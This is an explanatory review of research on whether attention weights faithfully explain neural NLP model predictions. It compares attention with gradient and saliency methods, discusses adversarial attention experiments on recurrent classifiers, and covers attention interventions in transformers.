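Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the item with the highest attention weight with that of removing another item chosen at random. Removing the top item usually changed the output more, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But many of the differences in effect were tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical recurrent networks, neither removal changed the predicted class in roughly 84% to 90% of test cases, although these networks typically attend over ten or fewer sentences. Serrano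 and Smith suggest that documents contain redundant information, so that several sentences in a question about sport would each be enough to classify it. If so, removing even the most important sentence can leave the predicted class unchanged.

The second test removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four orders:

- attention weight, highest first
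- random
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

The attention order often did better than a random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order found a smaller set than the attention order in more than half of the test cases. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Many decisions also did not change until most of the items had been removed, especially in flat recurrent networks with inputs of hundreds of words. Even when the attention order found the smaller set, that set was often too large to serve as an explanation.

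Decisions changed after far fewer removals with convolutional encoders in flat networks than with recurrent encoders, and after fewer still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. A recurrent encoder spreads the same signal over many hidden states, so the classifier can still use the signal in other states after the highest-weighted ones are removed.

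If any other order changes the decision with fewer removals, the attention order missed the smallest sufficient set, so this test doesn't depend on gradients being the correct measure of importance. In 14 of the 24 models, however, removing the top item by attention changed the decision more often than removing the top item by gradient. Removing the top item by the product of attention and gradient changed the decision more often than removing the top item by attention in every model.

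### Attention weights have no sign

Part of the gradient's advantage may come from its sign. Suppose three items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and support for the predicted class of −1, 3 and −0.5. The weighted total is 0.3, and the prediction holds as long as the total stays above zero. If the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 after each removal, removing the item with the highest weight raises the total to 1.6, because that item was evidence against the prediction. Removing the second item lowers the total to −0.86 and changes the decision. The gradient ranks this second item first, while attention weights can't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

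Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this problem. They remove the token with the largest explanation score, ignoring its sign, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. The explanation fails for that input if the score was positive but confidence rises, or if the score was negative but confidence falls. They average over three ways of removing a token (deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero and replacing it with a mask) to reduce the influence of any one method.

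| Explanation score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The table gives the share of inputs that failed. The third row suggests that the sign, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, explains only part of the drop in failures. Multiplying by the size of the gradient still gives scores that are never negative, yet it reduced failures as much as the sign did, and by more on AG News. The size of the gradient must therefore have led to a better choice of top token.

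The failures count against attention if highlighting "dragged" in a heat map means that the network predicted "negative" because of that word. The explanation is then wrong if the word pushed towards "positive". If highlighting means only that the word had a large effect, the direction doesn't matter. Most people probably read heat maps the first way, so a failure rate of 28% to 40% is a serious practical problem even if the second reading is more defensible.

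### Whether the other measures are a fair standard

Jain and Wallace wrote that they didn't intend gradients and leave-one-out scores as a ground truth. One difficulty is that importance can mean different things. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed. If the output is 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3, the output is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but x₁ contributes 0.2 and x₂ contributes 3. Sensitivity and saliency therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

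Whether attention agrees with another measure of importance can depend on which measure is used. In the small transformers that Meister and colleagues trained with softmax, the rank correlation (tau) between attention and a gradient measure of sensitivity was between 0.54 and 0.72. Between attention and leave-one-out scores for the same words, it was between 0.05 and 0.33.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked how well established importance methods agree with one another. They applied five to a bidirectional LSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets. One was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of a text. Another was Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over m steps between a blank baseline b and the real input x:

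IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with each gradient taken at b + (k/m)(x − b).

The averaging helps when a network is so confident that its gradient at the real input is close to zero. The third method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a baseline. The last two methods approximate SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. One builds on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT. The attention weights for DistilBERT come from attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers into one weight per token.

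The mean tau was 0.27 among the importance methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention, excluding comparisons between methods and their own SHAP versions. In the LSTM, the figures were 0.43 and 0.18. In DistilBERT, they were 0.11 and 0.17, so the importance methods agreed slightly better with attention than with one another.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by rank correlation unless they know the correct ranking. They argue that several rankings may be equally faithful, because each captures only a small part of what the model does. Even people would struggle to produce a single ranking for some tasks, such as when two words together create a contradiction between sentences and neither is obviously more important.

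This argument is convincing for DistilBERT, but less so for the networks that Jain and Wallace studied. On film reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.65 with each other in the LSTM, although they work very differently, while attention had a tau of no more than 0.25 with any method. When independent methods agree with each other but not with attention, that is some evidence against attention. But on SNLI, attention agreed with the methods about as well as most of them agreed with one another, which matches the exception that Jain and Wallace found. So their objection to attention is fairly strong for single texts in recurrent networks and weak for sentence pairs. For transformers, these correlations are inconclusive.

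*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the paper, reports similar results with Spearman and Pearson correlations, so the disagreement isn't specific to Kendall's tau. It recommends trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task, though asking people would test how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the model.

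### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers should stop using attention to find which input words mattered most to a prediction. Most papers in the debate have this goal, and their intended audience, at least implicitly, is a model developer who cares about faithfulness. Saliency methods such as gradients, Integrated Gradients and word removal are designed for this purpose. They account for the whole path from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one step, after the encoder has mixed information from the words. They also point out that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, and ask why those researchers don't just use the gradients.

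Convenience is also a weak reason to prefer attention weights. They are available after a single forward pass, but a gradient needs only an additional backward pass and takes one line of code in common software. Even in translation, where the attention plots of Bahdanau and colleagues first looked persuasive, saliency methods gave better word alignments than attention in work by Ding and colleagues, which Bastings and Filippova cite.

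They admit that saliency methods also have problems. Some give unreliable results, and deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because the word is missing. One score per word also can't show how words act together. They accept attention as a subject of research, for example to find out what different heads do, and as an aid for other users. They cite a study by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster when shown attention trained with human supervision than when shown ordinary or random attention.

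Their argument is persuasive for recurrent classifiers, where the encoder's mixing is a known problem that gradients avoid. But it doesn't settle which saliency method to use. Neely and colleagues found low agreement between methods in DistilBERT, so two developers who replace attention with different saliency methods may get quite different answers.

### Attention as an ingredient

A possible reply to Bastings and Filippova is that attention can still be useful as an input to a saliency method. The product of attention and gradient did well in Serrano and Smith's tests and in those by Liu and colleagues. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) developed this idea for BERT. Its method takes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each attention weight, sets negative gradients to zero,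 multiplies each gradient by its attention weight, and averages the products over all heads and layers. It then uses these averages to calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total fairly among players, which here are the tokens.

The first test of the rankings masked the top tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, where a larger fall is better. The second test kept only the top tokens, so a smaller fall is better. Each table cell gives the results in that order.

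| Ranking | SST-2 sentences | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| The same attention × gradient | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

BERT uses the final vector of its classification token to make its prediction. Attention from this token alone was much better than random, and adding gradients brought it close to SHAP with far less computation, since SHAP must run the model on many masked versions of each text. Eggen and colleagues show that the Shapley values for this version are proportional to the attention-gradient products, so the game theory contributes nothing to this particular result. They didn't include a ranking by ordinary input gradients, so the table doesn't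 show whether attention improves on gradients alone.

Models that generate text make the question harder, because each new token is a separate prediction with its own explanation. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared methods for scoring the importance of input tokens on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first found a flaw in an existing test, which keeps each input token with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives every token a high score therefore keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 tokens on average, while attention kept 17 and Integrated Gradients 18. When the test measured how well the kept tokens preserved the prediction, random scores got 0.132, above attention (0.052) and Integrated Gradients (0.089).

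Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen share of the text, then averaging performance over shares from 5% to 95%. They also proposed a method that combines gradients, value vectors and the match scores between queries and keys. It rescales the match scores to between 0 and 1 instead of applying the softmax, so it uses the scores from which attention weights are computed, not the weights themselves.

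Removing the tokens each method rated important gave the new method the best average in both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random importance scores. Raw attention from the last layer got 0.768 and 0.507, which looks no better than chance. But the first model's averages depend heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where results were several times higher than on the other datasets. Over the other four datasets, raw attention averages 0.567 in that model, the new method 0.550 and random scores 0.502.

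When they kept the important tokens instead, raw attention scored 0.493 and 0.461, well above random (0.427 and 0.365) and close to the four gradient-based methods (0.500 to 0.505 and 0.458 to 0.467). On this evidence, a developer would gain little by switching from attention to ordinary saliency in these models. But no method was reliable on short selections. Most did better than random scores only when the selection included more than about half of the text, far too much for a useful explanation.

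## Whether different attention can give the same prediction

It is hard to argue that a network gave an output because of the words it attended to if it would have given the same output with its attention on other words. Experiments on recurrent classifiers show that very different attention weights often give almost the same prediction. Whether this discredits the original weights as an explanation depends on where the replacement weights come from and whether a prediction can have more than one explanation.

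### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and took the median TVD between the new predictions and the original one. Shuffling nearly uniform weights would change little in any network, so they plotted this median against the largest weight in the original distribution. The predictions hardly changed for many texts that had a very large weight on one word.

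The clearest exception was the Diabetes dataset, where the task is to tell from hospital notes whether a patient has diabetes. When the classifier had predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are reliable signs of the disease, so the predicted probability drops when shuffling moves attention away from those words.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured how shuffling attention weights affects accuracy, including on tasks with two input texts. The results in this table are for recurrent networks with additive attention.

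| Dataset | Accuracy with learned weights | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4% | −0.9 points |
| SST | 83.4% | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7% | −5.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7% | −7.8 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7% | −41.0 |
| CNN (questions about articles) | 63.4% | −54.8 |

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the attention scores depend on. In a single-text classifier, the query is the same for every text, so each word's score depends only on that word's hidden state. They compare this to a gate that turns each word's contribution up or down, and argue that such weights don't reflect the network's reasoning. When the network takes two texts, the scores also depend on the other text, and they argue that attention then explains the output.

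The SNLI result has a simpler explanation. In this network, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states. The second sentence can affect the answer only through the attention weights, so shuffling them destroys the classifier's information about that sentence. Accuracy falls to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three classes. The weights are essential in this design, but that doesn't show that the words with the highest weights are the reason for the answer. Attention that works as a gate can still be faithful, since it can accurately show which contributions the network lets through.

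### Searching for very different weights

Jain and Wallace then searched for what they call adversarial attention, a distribution as far as possible from the original that leaves the prediction almost unchanged. In its simplest form, with α for the original weights and α′ for the new ones, the search is to

maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α′), ŷ(α)) ≤ ε,

where ŷ is the prediction. They set the tolerance ε to 0.01 for text classification. For question answering they used 0.05, because there are more possible answers and small changes to each can add up. The full version looks for several distributions at once and also rewards them for differing from one another.

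Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and in the heat map, "waste" appears largely responsible. The search found weights that highlight "was" instead and still give 0.01. Even randomly shuffling the weights changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output, so the original heat map is misleading.

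In most of the plotted datasets, the largest JSD that the search reached was close to the maximum of 0.69 for many texts. A large weight on one word made very different alternatives only slightly harder to find. Diabetes was again an exception, with low JSD values for positive cases and high values for negative ones.

### Why the prediction survives

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain these results by rewriting the classifier's final step. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns the averaged hidden states into a score z, and a larger z means a higher probability of the positive class. Because the attention weights sum to one, the bias can go inside the sum:

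z = W(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

The score is therefore a weighted average of the scores each hidden state would produce on its own. If those scores are all similar, changing the attention weights hardly changes the average.

In the earlier example, "the film dragged" has weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If one network gives the three hidden states scores of −5, −4.5 and −4.7, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.007 and 0.011 that the review is positive. If a second network gives them scores of 0, 0 and −7, the original weights give 0.009, but moving all the weight to "film" gives 0.5. With the original weights, the two networks have the same heat map and nearly the same prediction, but only the second network's prediction changes much when the weights change.

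Tutek and Šnajder found that many real classifiers resemble the first network. They calculated the probability of the predicted class from each hidden state separately and averaged it over the words of correctly classified texts. An uninformative state would give 0.5. With additive attention, the average was 0.89 on AG News, 0.71 on SST, 0.63 on IMDB and 0.57 on Anaemia. Shuffling reduced performance least on AG News and most on Anaemia, as the formula suggests, although 20 Newsgroups didn't fit the pattern.

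The tolerance also makes confident predictions easy to preserve. If the original probability is 0.01, any score below about −3.9 keeps the new probability within 0.01 of the original. If the original probability is 0.5, the score can't move by more than 0.04. A two-class output is a single number, so fixing it for a 179-word IMDB review still leaves 177 independent directions in which the attention weights could change.

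The film-review example is weaker in one respect, because the encoder mixes information between words, so attention on "was" may still make use of "waste". The two heat maps would then highlight different positions even though the prediction depended on the same word. A researcher could check this by deleting "waste" from the review and rerunning the network with each set of weights on the remaining words. If the output changed equally in both cases, a reader could correctly infer from the original heat map that the word mattered, but not that the network needed to attend to its position.

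### Weights as part of a trained network

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a researcher can't replace attention weights at will, because the network computes them with parameters that it learned together with the rest. Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

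Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. This is a good reason not to treat those weights as an equally good explanation of what the network did. But it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the original weights made little difference to the output. Holding the hidden states fixed and changing only the weights is the right way to test that claim, even if the network would never produce the new weights.

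Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, all on single-layer bidirectional LSTMs with two-class tasks.

#### Whether the task needs attention

They trained each classifier again with uniform attention weights. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the classifier finds. The maximum F1 is 1.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
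|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

"Attention is not not Explanation" concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It dropped the two news datasets from its other tests but kept SST as a borderline case.

However, a classifier may rely on attention even if another one could learn the task without it. When Vashishth and colleagues trained with uniform weights on IMDB, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but it fell by 6.3 points when they imposed uniform weights on a network that had learned its own. On 20 Newsgroups, one of the datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped, Tutek and Šnajder found that imposing uniform weights after training lowered F1 by 9.8 points with additive attention and 35.2 with dot-product attention.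 The uniform baseline therefore shows whether a task requires attention, but not whether a particular trained network uses it.

#### How much attention varies by chance

Wiegreffe and Pinter used their eight retrained classifiers as a baseline. On SST, attention changed surprisingly little between random seeds. For negative cases in Diabetes, it varied widely even between seeds, so the very different adversarial weights for those cases are less impressive.

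*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (Madhyastha and Jain, 2019) found more variation using ten seeds and similar networks. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between runs, and results on the Diabetes dataset were especially unstable. Explanations from gradients and LIME also varied, so the problem isn't specific to attention.

As with the heads of language models, an attention heat map from one trained copy is therefore weak evidence about the design in general, though it may describe that copy correctly.

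#### Training a network to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. With a for the adversary and b for the original, the loss for each text is

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b).

A larger λ rewards differences in attention more strongly. With λ = 0, the network only has to imitate the predictions, so it is a useful baseline. The table compares this baseline with the adversary that had the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4.

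| Dataset | Imitator TVD | Imitator JSD | Adversary TVD | Adversary JSD | Adversary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.906 |
| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.775 |
| Anaemia | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.942 |
| SST | 0.032 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.823 |

On IMDB, raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 increased the average change in predictions by only 0.003. A larger λ gave a JSD of 0.615, almost nine tenths of the maximum, with a TVD of 0.022 and an F1 of 0.905. Attention was harder to manipulate on Diabetes, where a JSD of 0.646 came with an F1 of only 0.690.

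Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they add that Jain and Wallace's search considerably exaggerates how easy it is. The search chose weights separately for each text, which allowed larger differences in attention for the same change in predictions. In one positive review, it put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread attention over several words.

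Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this test proves much. The adversary has to copy the original network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards similar patterns in the data and similar attention. A network that only had to be equally accurate might be able to produce attention that differs more from the original's.

The adversary also has new hidden states, because training changes the whole network. Information that the original stored at "waste" may be stored elsewhere in the adversary. Wen and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the adversarial attention weights still tracked the hidden states that carried the most information about the output. So a trained adversary shows that the data and the design don't determine where a network attends, but it can't show that the original network's attention weights were irrelevant to its predictions. The search with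 fixed hidden states tests their relevance more directly, although the weights it finds are unrealistic.

#### Using the weights to guide a simpler model

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights help a model that can't use context. They replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, gave it a fixed set of attention weights for each text, and trained it on the same task.

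| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes F1 | Anaemia F1 | SST F1 | IMDB F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and much better than with adversarial weights on every dataset except Anaemia. These adversaries were trained with a stronger reward for different attention than those in the previous table. On Diabetes, the adversary was a worse classifier than the original LSTM, which may account for some of the gap between 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.503 with the adversary's. The IMDB result is easier to interpret because the adversary itself had an F1 of 0.905, yet the simple model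 did worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones.

This is good evidence that ordinary attention isn't arbitrary and tends to favour words useful for the task, but it is weaker evidence that attention is faithful. An adversary's weights could correctly show which hidden states it uses and still be useless to a model that receives only the word at each position. The LSTM also computes its weights after processing the whole text, so they can partly reflect its conclusion. For example, it could give more weight to positive words whenever it has identified a review as positive. Those weights would help the simple model even if the words had little to do with the LSTM's conclusion.

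### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Jain and Wallace showed that many predictions of recurrent classifiers barely depend on the exact attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are still informative about the task, and that the results differ greatly between datasets. Neither pair showed that attention is a faithful explanation in general, or that it never is. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of their work, cautions against a single answer for all models and recommends testing each task.

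The remaining disagreement is about exclusivity, or whether an explanation has to be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this requirement for explanations that only have to be plausible, but accept that it is well defined for explanations meant to show how the inputs lead to the output. They write that if a network can make the same prediction with many different sets of attention weights, analysing its attention doesn't show how it uses the inputs. They therefore advise caution to anyone looking for one true explanation in the weights.

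Exclusivity seems too strict when a text contains several sufficient reasons. Naim and Asher (2024) point out in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that several passages of a film review might each be enough to make it favourable. If a critic praises both the acting and the script, a heat map that highlights either one could identify a real reason. Jain and Wallace anticipate this reply. They think the model should highlight all the sufficient reasons, but accept that others may be satisfied with one.

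But if attention can move to "was" without changing the prediction because every hidden state already contains the verdict, the new weights don't identify another reason in the text, and the original weights don't show where the verdict came from. The scores of individual hidden states can help distinguish this case from redundant reasons. The reasons are redundant if only the states near the praise for the acting and the script predict a positive review. If the states at "was" and "the" predict it just as confidently, the heat map is little evidence of which words mattered.

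Requiring a unique explanation would also rule out much more than attention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm a network has learned and the parts that carry it out. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several parts of the network each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part allowed more than one interpretation. Two algorithms also passed a stricter test, in which the researchers changed the network's internal values and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

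These explanations were incompatible because they were different accounts of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. The networks were tiny, so we can't infer from the result how common the problem is in language models. But the result makes it hard to reject attention as an explanation for not being unique while accepting other explanations with the same defect.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a more practical standard, under which an explanation doesn't have to be the only one, as long as it predicts what the network will do or helps people control it. The heat map of the film review still fails this standard. A reader who sees "waste" highlighted would expect the prediction to change if the network attended elsewhere, and it didn't. That expectation would be wrong even if nobody had proposed another heat map. For positive cases in Diabetes, the same expectation is usually right,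 so attention is a better explanation there.

### Making attention harder to replace

Tutek and Šnajder tried to make predictions depend more on the weights. They suspected that hidden states lose information about their own words, because nothing in a classification task rewards keeping it. Their most effective remedy, which they call tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state hₜ and the vector eₜ of the word at that position:

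penalty = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

Here T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried training the network to guess masked words, and appending each word's vector to its hidden state. These results are averages of five runs on IMDB with additive attention, with F1 as a percentage.

| Classifier | F1 with its own weights | Drop after shuffling | Drop with uniform weights |
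|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | 13.4 | 10.0 |
| Word vectors appended | 88.3 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Also guesses masked words | 87.5 | 26.5 | 22.8 |
| Tied to word vectors | 87.1 | 43.3 | 56.2 |

Appending the word vectors made almost no difference, probably because the classifier could still make its predictions from the rest of the hidden state alone. Tying, which changes the hidden states themselves, reduced the average probability that individual states gave for the predicted class from 0.63 to 0.53, so most states were nearly neutral and the prediction depended on the few that weren't.

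The size of the drops needs careful interpretation. When most hidden states are nearly neutral, replacing the weights leaves many reviews close to the boundary between the classes, and a slight bias can push most of them to the same side. A classifier that never predicts the positive class has an F1 of 0. This happened on the Diabetes dataset after every change to the weights, so Tutek and Šnajder left it out of their comparison.

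They argue that such fragility counts in favour of attention, because fewer alternative weights give the same prediction. That is reasonable, but a prediction can depend on the weights even if the highlighted words aren't the ones that matter. They don't consider their remedy sufficient, and call for tests on texts where people have marked the relevant words. As with the Diversity LSTM, the new heat maps apply only to the new classifier.

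### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Recent reviews often apply these results to transformers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) treats adversarial attention as fundamentally undermining the use of raw attention maps as causal explanations, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites the same findings when discussing transformers. Kadem and Zheng present the findings as a reason to intervene on attention heads instead of just inspecting them. That is sensible advice, but the original experiments don't show how easily attention can be replaced in a transformer.

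Differences between recurrent classifiers and transformer language models could make it easier or harder to change attention without changing the prediction. A recurrent classifier applies its single attention distribution just before the output, so changing it can affect only one weighted average. In a transformer, changing the attention in one layer alters the queries, keys and value vectors of later layers, which may amplify the change or compensate for it. Residual connections and other heads also give information alternative routes, which makes any one distribution easier to replace. But a language model outputs probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, and keeping all of them the same is a much stricter requirement than keeping one probability near 0.01.

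When Tutek and Šnajder added layers to the ordinary LSTM, the drop from shuffling on IMDB shrank from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With more layers, the same information has more chances to spread over all the hidden states before the attention layer. But they call these experiments preliminary, and the extra layers were recurrent, with attention still applied only once.

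Vashishth and colleagues tested transformers by shuffling the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation model. Performance fell substantially, even when BERT classified single texts, a kind of task where altering attention had hardly affected recurrent classifiers. In the translation model, performance fell most when shuffling cut off information from the source text.

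In contrast, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, found that transformers could do without much of their text-specific attention. They replaced each head's attention map with its average over many texts, so that the head attended in the same way to every text. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read text in both directions, on six tasks. Replacing every map lowered scores by a relative 8% on average and by no more than 20%. Replacing half of the maps usually made little difference. Better models lost more, which suggests that they make more use of text-specific attention.

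The two results are compatible, because an average map preserves much of what shuffling destroys. About 90% of the average maps in one RoBERTa model had a pattern in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on special markers. A transformer may need these regular patterns even if it can often work without the rest. How much it can lose depends on the task. In the same model, replacing every map reduced accuracy on film-review sentences from 0.91 to 0.87, and the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical from 0.47 to 0.31.

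Neither experiment repeats Jain and Wallace's test. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, so the classifier could adapt to the changes. They also compared scores over whole datasets, and two models can have the same accuracy but disagree about many individual texts. Their results show that a transformer's internal vectors often remain useful without text-specific attention, but not that any particular prediction would have stayed the same.

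## What changes when attention is altered inside language models

Altering a language model's attention can reverse its answer or have no measurable effect. The result depends on which heads and tokens the researcher chooses, and on whether the attention weights changed enough for a meaningful test.

### Types of intervention

Researchers can change a language model's attention weights to see what it does with different ones. A heat map can't show this because it only displays the weights that accompanied an output. How much we can conclude from an intervention depends on exactly what the researcher changed.

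| Intervention | What changes | What a different output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a head | The head's whole output | The model was using something from that head |
| Replace a head's attention map | The weights, but not the value vectors | The model needed weights unlike the replacement |
| Bias the scores | The weight on chosen tokens | The amount of attention to those tokens matters |
| Edit the queries or keys | One cause of the weights | The output depends on attention with that cause |

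Researchers usually remove an attention head by setting its output to zero. Kadem and Zheng describe a less disruptive method that replaces the output with its average over a dataset, because later layers may never have received a zero in training.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, varied how often two symbols appeared in an otherwise fixed prompt and measured how strongly Pythia-410M preferred one of two answers. Removing between 1 and 12 of the model's 384 attention heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect of the counts. This shows that the model used those heads, but not that their attention patterns were responsible, because removing a head removes its attention weights and value vectors together.

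### Biasing attention towards chosen tokens

Dangal and Shakya changed only the scores. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help to carry context along a sentence, so that more attention to these function words might help a model use distant text. They added a bias B to each token's score before the softmax:

weights = softmax(scores + B), where B = δ for function words and 0 for all other tokens.

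As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out, adding a bias is the same as multiplying a token's weight by a constant and rescaling. The largest bias Dangal and Shakya tried was δ = 2, which multiplies the weight by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. At this setting, mean attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% to 24%.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points, but this may well be noise, because it comes from only two random seeds and occurred with a δ of 0.1, which multiplies a weight by at most 1.11.

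These results are evidence against the idea that extra attention to function words helps, but they are a weak test of whether attention matters, because the reported shift was small in absolute terms. The mean weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

The measured shift of 16% is also smaller than the formula suggests. If function words initially held a tenth of a head's weight, a δ of 2 would make each one's weight 4.5 times as large. The check may have included other tokens, whose weights fell, since the paper elsewhere gives the same 0.0113 as OPT's average weight on all tokens five positions back. If so, the real shift at function words could be larger than 16%. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only at five positions back, although the results they most want to explain are at 40 to 90 tokens.

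They also applied the same bias to every head in every layer, so benefits in some heads could have cancelled damage in others. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", but their only formula for it concerns attention weights, so it isn't clear how degradation relates to the quality of the predictions.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through the attention they receive. They found that inserting commas at clause boundaries damaged GPT-2's predictions about a quarter as much, at 80 tokens, as inserting random content words. But they inserted the content words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference. Their conclusion also separates hidden states from attention too sharply. In a transformer, a comma's hidden state can affect other positions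 only if some head attends to the comma, or to a token that has already received information from it. A safer conclusion is that these models gain little when function words get more attention than the models learned to give them.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that make models follow instructions better by raising attention to the instruction. PASTA acts on selected heads, while SpotLight gives the instruction a set minimum share of the attention in every head. An intervention can therefore work even when it acts on every head, though SpotLight, unlike Dangal and Shakya's intervention, adjusts its bias for each query.

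The choice of tokens probably matters more, because extra attention weight on a token helps only if its value vector makes the right output more likely. An instruction such as "answer in French" contains information that should change the next word, while most commas don't.

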